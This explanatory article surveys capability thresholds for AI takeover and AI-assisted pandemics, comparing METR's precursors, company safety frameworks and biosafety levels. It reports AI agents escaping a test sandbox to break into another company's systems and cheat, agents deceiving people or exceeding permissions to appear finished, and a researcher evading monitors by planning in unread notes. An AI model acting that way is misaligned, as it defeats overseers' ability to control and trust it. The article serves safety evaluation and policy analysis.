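# Capability thresholds for AI takeover and AI-enabled pandemics, and the trackers that measure progress toward them

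## What is a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system that triggers further assessment, stronger safeguards or limits on use. Most companies that build the most capable general-purpose models publish these thresholds in their safety policies and test new models against them. Two thresholds concern harm on the largest scale. The first is the level at which AI systems could irreversibly gain control over human institutions or resources. Researchers call this loss of control takeover. The second is the level at which a model could help people obtain, make or design a pathogen that spreads widely, when they could not have done so without it.

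Neither catastrophe has happened, so there is no accident record to use in setting a safe level. Developers instead test for abilities that the harm would require, and decide beforehand what they will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives two practical reasons for deciding early: protection against biological or cyber attack can be slow and expensive to prepare, and a company without a set threshold tends to decide case by case. There is also a technical reason, which is that a model's abilities emerge in training instead of being programmed one at a time. As *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out, developers can therefore learn what a model can do only by testing it, and tests sometimes miss abilities.

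A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be safe enough to release with safeguards. The Forum's later report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), separates two judgements. The developer first asks whether the model has abilities that could lead to extreme harm without safeguards. If it does, the developer asks whether the safeguards it can add make the model acceptable to deploy or to train further. The Forum supports this "if-then" arrangement partly on economic grounds, because a company can avoid paying for heavy protection years early and still have a trigger for paying before it is too late.

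### Four kinds of threshold

Thresholds can also measure things other than ability. The easiest to count is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. More compute has generally meant more ability, but better algorithms weaken that relationship. A small, efficient model can have harmful abilities and still fall below the threshold, while a large, harmless one can exceed it and take up evaluators' time. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute works at best as a first filter.

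A risk threshold limits the harm itself, usually by setting a maximum probability for a given size of loss. In an example from the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can hold aircraft to that figure because they have decades of data and understand how aircraft fail. They have little data on frontier AI and little understanding of how it fails, and a general-purpose model has no single use for which to estimate the probability of harm. Some of the experts whom the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together in 2025 objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair reason not to dismiss risk thresholds for AI as hopeless, but regulators would still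 need data to estimate the probabilities.

Capability thresholds fall between the two. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Evaluators can test for something like that today, but not for a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. However, a capability threshold doesn't account for who has access to the model, what other resources they have, or how well society could respond. The Forum calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk".

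To set an outcome threshold, a developer names outcomes that it regards as intolerable, writes scenarios that could produce them, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable any of those scenarios. Meta is the main user of this approach. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces Meta's outcomes in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. A new model does not uniquely enable a scenario if another company's model already offers comparable help, and a series of releases that each add a little risk can raise the total risk a lot. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It is a problem for any policy that counts only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists.

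Capability thresholds have become the most common kind, mainly because capabilities can be measured. But someone still has to work out how much less safe a given capability makes the world, a step that several of the experts at the OECD meeting singled out as hard.

### Nine dangerous capabilities

The list of AI capabilities that the field worries about draws heavily on *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). Its lead authors worked at Google DeepMind, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper defines extreme harm as on the order of tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order, such as a war between states or the disempowerment of governments and publics. It names nine capabilities that could contribute to such harm.

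| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, act effectively once inside, and avoid detection |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict their effect on a person, and keep track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
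| Political strategy | Model a social setting with many actors well enough to gain and use influence in it |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones, biological weapons included |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many interdependent steps, and adapt them to obstacles, adversaries and unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks, or greatly speed up people who do so |
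| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and real use apart, and know facts about itself and its surroundings |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, earn money, buy computing power and run many other AI systems |

Shevlane and colleagues did not claim the list was complete. They left out skills that are useful for nearly everything, such as reading text or browsing the internet, and they expected the worst scenarios to combine several entries. A model may not need every listed capability itself, since a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply what is missing. The list also has no levels. For example, it includes long-horizon planning but doesn't specify how long a plan would have to be to cause concern. Companies later had to define levels in their policies, and public trackers such as TakeOverBench, which follow scores across models over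 time, face the same problem.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them for harm. They called tests of this propensity "alignment evaluations" and expected them to be harder to build than tests of capability, because a model can behave well in every test and differently when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). A capability threshold applies the same reasoning. It describes what a model could do if the user or the model intended harm, regardless of whether either does.

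### Misuse and loss of control

Intentions still matter when evaluators decide what to test and how to test it. Pandemic-enabling thresholds concern misuse, in which a person wants the harm and the AI helps, while takeover thresholds concern loss of control, in which the AI acts on its own against what its operators want. For misuse, evaluators can compare a person who has the model with a similar person who does not. They can't make this comparison for takeover, because there is no human attacker whose performance the model improves.

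*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous while obeying instructions, or disobey them without doing harm. The categories can also overlap. In Musheno's example, from July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get answers that would help them cheat. Humans had set the underlying objective, but the models worked out much of the route themselves, and nobody had asked them to take it. If a criminal had used the same offensive skill, it would have counted as plain misuse, so one test of cyber ability can bear on both kinds of threshold.

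### From a test score to a harm

Evaluators test smaller tasks, never the catastrophe itself, and infer the risk of catastrophe from the results in a series of steps. They often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows comparison between models. For example, a model might score well on questions about solving problems in laboratory work. Inferring from that score that the model could help someone cause a pandemic requires assuming that the score reflects a real ability, that the ability removes an obstacle for a particular kind of person, and that this person could then do everything else needed to cause one.

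A model may score poorly on a test because it cannot do the task, or only because the evaluators did not get its best performance. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, describes the most demanding elicitation as a combination of careful prompting, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work through a task in steps, and extra training on relevant data. How much elicitation a test needs depends on which attackers the evaluators are worried about, since only sophisticated ones might go to this much effort. Researchers may find better methods only later. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking such models to reason step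 by step could significantly improve their performance. A model could also underperform on purpose.

Even with perfect elicitation, a score measures performance only on the test task, which is a proxy for the dangerous one. Failing the proxy shows that a model is safe only if any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. If a model could reach the same end without the tested skill, its failure is no evidence of safety. A model may also pass the proxy and still be unable to do the real task. That false alarm causes expense and delay, whereas wrongly concluding that a model is safe allows a dangerous model to be released.

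The next inference depends on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability leads to harm and through whom. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts either start with a catastrophe and ask where AI would help, or start with what models can do and ask how that might lead to harm. They draw on expert interviews, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. The inference assumes that they have thought of every route to harm that matters.

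CSIS describes an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate, with some rungs already in place (money, training, equipment) and others missing. An AI model matters if it supplies missing rungs. The usual measure is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from having the AI, compared with a stated baseline such as internet access alone. Musheno reports one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial tested mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a real laboratory and found no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. The results are compatible because the first study assessed written protocols and the second assessed physical work. Treating the first result as a measure of pandemic risk assumes that the attacker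 could complete the remaining steps. The second result does not show whether later models would have an effect.

To get early warning about future models, developers also look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this works only if the precursor is necessary for the dangerous capability and appears early enough for a test to catch it, and if evaluators test often enough to notice it. They see no rigorous way at present to establish the first two conditions, because nobody can reliably predict the order in which abilities emerge or the size of the gap between them. For example, two abilities with a common cause might emerge together.

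More broadly, they find that the chain holds up better for misuse than for autonomous systems. Expert evaluators can hope to anticipate the routes a human attacker would think of, and can give themselves better access to the model than the attacker will have. An autonomous system might notice routes that humans overlook, and evaluators would need to know the true limit of its abilities to rule that out. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that regulators should make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and should halt development where the justification fails. The Frontier Model Forum has similar doubts but treats capability thresholds as a workable compromise while risk estimates remain poor. Its members are the companies that would have to halt, though that does not make its argument wrong. Both sides largely agree that the evidence is weak, but they disagree about who should bear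 the consequences.

### The spread of company frameworks

METR says it introduced the idea of a company policy built on these principles in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. The earliest examples were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. People in the field now call such policies frontier safety frameworks.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it had chosen them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. A company could base its thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates,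 safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. In a parallel statement, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists help with biological and chemical weapons and AI's ability to evade human oversight among the risks.

By December 2025, METR had counted twenty signatories and twelve published policies, nine of which included capability thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers by what models can do.

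Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the policies' effectiveness is uncertain, because there are few outside checks on compliance and the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power. An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that in many cases the frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their possible effects in the world.

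The policies also cover some threats more than others. In METR's comparison, the threats that companies address most often include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Only some policies cover autonomous replication and deliberate deception of developers, which bear more directly on takeover. Google DeepMind labelled its levels for models that might undermine human control "illustrative".

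## What would an AI have to be able to do to take over?

In a November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, METR argued for judging takeover risk from precursor capabilities. It considered some researchers' prediction that sufficiently advanced AI could decisively defeat human civilisation, disempower governments and possibly kill large numbers of people. METR acknowledged wide disagreement about how likely this is in the foreseeable future. The abilities needed seemed far off at the time, so METR looked for two less demanding ones that would make a takeover much more plausible.

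### METR's two precursors

One precursor is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or that sets off a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.) The other is rogue replication, meaning that AI systems can acquire the resources they need to run independently of humans, hold on to them, and evade shutdown. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

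1. If AI systems have neither precursor, the risk of takeover is likely to be low.
2. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has neither, and OpenAI's models over the following six months are unlikely to gain either if progress stays on trend.
3. So the risk of takeover from those models is very low.

This argument can only give reasons to worry less about a takeover. A model that speeds up research tenfold while doing what its developers want has not taken over anything, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. METR worries that such a model could cause or amplify many kinds of risk if someone stole it or its developers handled it carelessly. Finding a precursor would therefore be a reason to investigate much more closely, but only weak evidence that a takeover was coming.

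The second premise covers future models because a developer can use a model internally, and lose control of it, before releasing it. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of software tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours 42 minutes (its 50% time horizon). METR then projected this time horizon forward on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house 60 days earlier. The worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought that most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours.

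Getting from 20 hours to a judgement about the precursors took more steps. For research speed, METR relied on a point about checking. Someone has to review, correct and understand code that an AI has written, and METR thinks that in at least some areas this takes more than a tenth of the time that writing the code would have taken. If people still spend a fraction *r* of the original time on a piece of work, the speed-up on that work cannot exceed 1/*r*. With *r* at one tenth the ceiling is ten, and with *r* at one quarter it is four. A speed-up of more than tenfold would therefore need close to full automation of engineering, with very little human oversight. METR did not expect that from agents that would still fail many day-long tasks. (An agent here is a model equipped with tools and left to work through a task on its own.)

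The ceiling holds only while people keep checking the code. A company under pressure could skip the review and go faster by using code nobody had read. METR's estimate concerns what agents would be reliable enough to do, but managers might trust them before they are that reliable.

For rogue replication, METR gave the most weight to reliability. A rogue AI would have to earn money and keep computers running while fraud-prevention teams and the police tried to find it, and a single mistake could expose it. METR expected the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time to be about a quarter of the length of those they complete half the time. Even 80% reliability is low for this purpose. An agent that has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of ten necessary steps, and can't recover from a failure, would complete all ten about 11% of the time. Real agents can sometimes recover, but that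 is harder when someone is hunting for them.

METR also drew on experience outside its tests. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's own trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing in productivity from AI tools. METR therefore treated test scores as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. This was reasonable for the agents of 2025 but might not hold for later ones. By June 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had found agents doing significant engineering work inside AI companies.

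METR acknowledged that the trend itself is the other weak point. It had been publishing forward projections for only about eight months, and said an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could make its extrapolation wrong.

### Sabotage inside institutions

METR itself named an exception to the first premise. AI systems might contribute to a takeover by sabotaging work at AI developers or other institutions that make heavy use of AI agents. Undetected sabotage could leave people less able to prevent a takeover later. An AI could do this without speeding up research tenfold or surviving on its own, because the institution using it would supply the computers, the passwords and a legitimate reason for access.

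METR had assessed this risk for the earlier GPT-5 but left most of that assessment out of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. As it worked on the problem, it found it harder to say which kinds of sabotage should count, and it thought a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer. The conclusion about takeover is therefore weaker than the three-line argument suggests, because METR had good reason to think two routes were closed but had not fully examined a third that it knew about.

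METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents already working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. It judged that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

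A rogue deployment of this kind is much easier than rogue replication, because the agents can use the company's servers and don't have to earn money or rent their own. The agents were limited by their ability to stay hidden. METR found them much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary than at building software. To test how much protection the safeguards added, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher planned in private notes that the monitors didn't read. Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the notes.

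METR found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An agent that starts an unauthorised process to pass a test shows some of the skills needed for sabotage, but without the motive to seize power.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for this situation, which it calls "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The threshold covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises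 the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic means the threshold to apply to AI use within AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic thinks it may later apply to AI in government.

Two of the three conditions concern how the model is used, so Anthropic heads its list "capability or usage threshold". A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access and relying on it more, and no test of the model alone would detect the change.

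### The 40-hour warning level

Both precursors are hard to test directly, so a single number that could serve as a warning would be useful. METR offered one in its August 2025 report on GPT-5: a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week for a skilled person. People have since overstated this figure by quoting it as the level of autonomy that takeover requires. In an online discussion of TakeOverBench, a METR researcher first called it the organisation's working lower bound, then decided that was too strong and called it an initial guess at a warning threshold for rogue replication and tenfold research speed. He also wasn't sure that anyone could measure time horizons that long.

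The same researcher did not know exactly how METR arrived at the figure, but he gave one reason in its favour. People generally can't start a viable company with a plan that takes only about a week of work. An AI that managed something equivalent while evading detection would have to make heavy use of its advantages over people. It would also need to have overcome many of its present weaknesses, such as poor performance against adversaries and in settings with many agents.

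This is a sensible argument for a lower bound. It gives a reason to think that an AI below 40 hours is unlikely to support itself in secret, but not that an AI above 40 hours can. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report is consistent with this, since METR judged that even 20 hours was below what either precursor would need. METR also tested the model five times on each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game built to a specification. The model failed every time, though one attempt at the stargazing program got noticeably further than GPT-5 had.

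The comparison with a company is weaker than it looks, because most founders build one through many shorter tasks, keeping notes and hiring people to do the rest. An AI with a time horizon of 20 hours might get far the same way, particularly if it could run many copies of itself. Its success would depend on how well it noticed and fixed its mistakes between tasks, which a time horizon doesn't measure directly.

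Evidence also suggests that completing long software tasks and surviving in secret are fairly separate abilities. METR reports that by mid-2026, agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the source code, including some that would have taken people weeks. These results don't establish a 40-hour time horizon, which METR would estimate over a broader mix of tasks. Yet the same agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment. A 40-hour horizon is still a useful prompt for closer testing, but it is not a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous agents.

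### How developers define their thresholds

Developers have put most of their effort into thresholds for automating AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have at least one, meant to mark the point at which the automation would be great enough to matter.

Anthropic sets its threshold at AI systems that can do all the work of big, leading research teams, or speed it up enormously, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now it tests only AI research. It will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic requires all of the following:

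- It observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the baseline rate. The baseline has to be both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI research.
- The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
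- If the trend continued, it would seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of AI progress squares the yearly gain, because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. At twice the rate, they would fit two such years into one and gain 9 × 9 = 81×, not 18×. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because it wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified the distinction in April, after readers pointed out that its earlier wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could mean either.

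The July revision settled another ambiguity in a way that makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose AI tools greatly speed up research, but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down by as much, so overall progress looks normal. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it sees a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than speed up. METR's tenfold precursor could be met in this situation, because it compares researchers using AI with the same researchers working without it. Anthropic's choice makes sense given its aim of catching the start of dramatic self-improvement. But if the shortage ended, progress could jump with no earlier warning from this part of the definition. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

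OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High cannot be deployed until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a model at Critical needs such safeguards during development. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist or by progress that, for several months, delivers a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

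The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never says how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. This is a fair objection to the research-scientist criterion. The fivefold speed-up criterion is much more definite, but OpenAI could confirm that it had been met only after several months of very fast progress, when a warning would be of limited use. The essay also objects that OpenAI itself judges whether the red line has been crossed. In the documentation for its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

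Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, has two "critical capability levels" for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to speed up their work and this has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework doesn't put a number on "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level, to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment.

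Google DeepMind may judge these levels by how much its models have sped up its own research, as well as by test results. Evaluators testing for weapons risks have to worry that an attacker will try harder than they did to get dangerous work out of a model. But Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its staff should be among the first to know if its models could transform that research.

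Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, use red and yellow lines to classify models by risk in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A red line is a threshold they regard as intolerable, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator that comes before it. A model below the yellow line is suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. Between the lines, it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Past the red line, they would suspend its development or deployment. They apply the scheme to uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, among other risks. When classifying a model, they consider its capabilities, where people would deploy it, and who or what poses the threat.

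| Threshold | Ability named | Number | Danger or early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: AI research | Speeds up AI researchers, compared with having no AI | More than 10× | Early warning (a precursor) |
| METR: rogue replication | Acquires resources, keeps them and evades shutdown | None | Early warning (a precursor) |
| METR: time horizon | Completes long software tasks half the time | 40 hours | Early warning of both precursors |
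| Anthropic: automated research | Replaces all its researchers, or dramatically accelerates AI progress | Cost within 5×, or 2× the rate of progress | Danger |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage, given its access and skill | None | Danger |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Acts as a capable engineer assisting every researcher | None | Danger if deployed without safeguards |
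| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Fully automates AI research | 5× the 2024 pace, for several months | Danger even during development |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | None | Danger, with an earlier alert |
| Google DeepMind: automation | Replaces any AI research team at Google | Roughly comparable cost | Danger, with an earlier alert |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | Understands its setting and gets round basic oversight | None | Early warning |
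| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Several, including self-replication and AI research | Varies by test | Yellow for warning, red for danger |

The multiples in the table mostly aren't comparable. METR's tenfold figure refers to how fast researchers work, while Anthropic's twofold and OpenAI's fivefold figures refer to how fast AI improves. Faster researchers still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments, so a tenfold gain in research speed could produce a much smaller gain in the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's figure should be easier to reach than OpenAI's, though the two companies count progress differently and measure it from different baselines.

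Companies have been much less definite about autonomy. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication that automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint for further evaluation, because it decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify those safeguards. Its current list of thresholds has no separate entry for replication. According to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI classes autonomous replication as a research category, for risks that it doesn't yet understand well enough to test properly.

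OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. This one does have three tiers for loss of control. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it has escaped human control. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can gain resources and expand "against active countermeasures", which is very close to rogue replication. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

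Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a "tracked capability level", a type of threshold it introduced in April 2026 for significant risks that appear earlier than severe ones. A model reaches this level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind then reviews the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company. The threshold is deliberately low, since evaluators don't have to show that the model could undermine control.

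### One ability, several, or many systems in place

These definitions reflect a disagreement about which abilities an AI would need to take over. One view is that the ability to do AI research matters far more than the rest. Anthropic says that automated AI research alone could speed up AI progress so much that every other threat on its list develops very quickly. If so, there is little point in waiting for a model that can also persuade, hack and plan years ahead, because a model that can do AI research will help to build one. METR uses research speed as a precursor for similar reasons. The argument depends largely on whether automated research would keep accelerating or run into limits such as computing power and the time that experiments take. Nobody has observed the process long enough to know.

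Others expect a takeover to need several abilities at once. Shevlane and colleagues thought the worst scenarios would combine several of their nine capabilities, and TakeOverBench follows them by listing the abilities needed for each of four scenarios. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers combine autonomy, deception and unauthorised action. If this is right, an AI's weakest necessary skill limits how dangerous it is, and a high average benchmark score could be misleading. METR's findings inside the companies support this for present systems, where strong engineering combined with poor stealth allowed only a small rogue deployment. That limit may not last, because the skill holding a model back may improve suddenly.

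A third possibility is that no single system needs to be very capable. If companies and governments hand enough of their work to AI agents, the agents will already hold much of the power they would otherwise have to seize. To take over, they would still need shared or compatible aims and a way to act before people withdrew their access. Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to this possibility, since it requires only a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge when access is extensive. Capability tests are least useful for measuring this risk, because it can grow while every score stays the same. Measuring it would require tracking what agents are permitted to do, how closely people check them, and how hard it would be to manage without them.

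METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its public release. Capability thresholds still matter, because agents with extensive access need some skill to misuse it undetected. But an agent with wide access and little supervision would need less skill than one that has to break in from outside, so a single threshold for both would be too high for the first or too low for the second.

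## How much help with biology counts as pandemic-enabling?

Unlike takeover thresholds, which describe what an AI could do on its own, biological thresholds describe what people could do with its help. Developers therefore have to specify which people, how much help, and what kind of weapon. Most have settled on two levels. At the lower level, a model can help people with limited training make a known kind of biological weapon. At the higher level, it can help experts create a new threat.

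These levels require different abilities. A novice attempting a known weapon lacks skills that other people have, and a model could supply some of them by explaining and troubleshooting. An expert attempting a new weapon needs knowledge that hardly anyone has, so the model would have to contribute original science. The lower level is worrying mainly because so many people have a basic scientific education, and the higher level is worrying mainly because a new pathogen could do more damage than existing ones.

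The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI define the lower level slightly differently. Their shared criterion is whether a model significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources. Several companies also had a level for experts or state programmes, but the companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help for low-skilled people.

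### Mass casualties and pandemics

A biological weapon can kill many people without starting a pandemic. Toxins cannot reproduce, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the number of victims depends mostly on how many people the attack itself exposes. A pandemic requires a pathogen that spreads between people, with each case causing more than one other on average. If each case causes two more, a single infection leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of transmission, so the eventual harm depends little on the size of the original attack.

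Most thresholds don't distinguish between contagious and non-contagious weapons. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's critical capability level referred to "a mass casualty event", so a model could reach it by helping with a non-contagious agent. OpenAI's High level includes chemical weapons, which aren't contagious. This breadth is sensible for a safety policy, since non-contagious weapons are worth guarding against too, but it means that a model can cross a company's biological threshold without being pandemic-enabling.

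Pandemics are a concern at the novice level as well as the expert level, because some known pathogens are contagious. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in May 2025 that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had linked help for novices to attempts to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. He said Anthropic's modelling suggested this "might be possible".

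The definition closest to a pandemic threshold is CB-2, Anthropic's level for new chemical and biological weapons whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. CB-2 doesn't require the weapon to be contagious, but it would be hard for an agent that doesn't spread to do that much harm. OpenAI's Critical level instead refers to a new agent as dangerous as those in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That category includes smallpox, which is contagious, and anthrax, which effectively isn't.

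### The definitions compared

In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and STEM for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The CB-1 and CB-2 entries follow Anthropic's July 2026 policy, and the rest follow the wording the Forum collected in May 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
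| OpenAI: High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering of a regulated or new one without human intervention | None |
| Anthropic: CBRN-3 (replaced) | People with basic STEM backgrounds | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
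| Anthropic: CBRN-4 (replaced) | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially better CBRN weapons development | None |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 |
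| Google DeepMind: critical capability level | A "low-resourced actor" | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | None |
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools |

OpenAI's definitions may soon change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the whole Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

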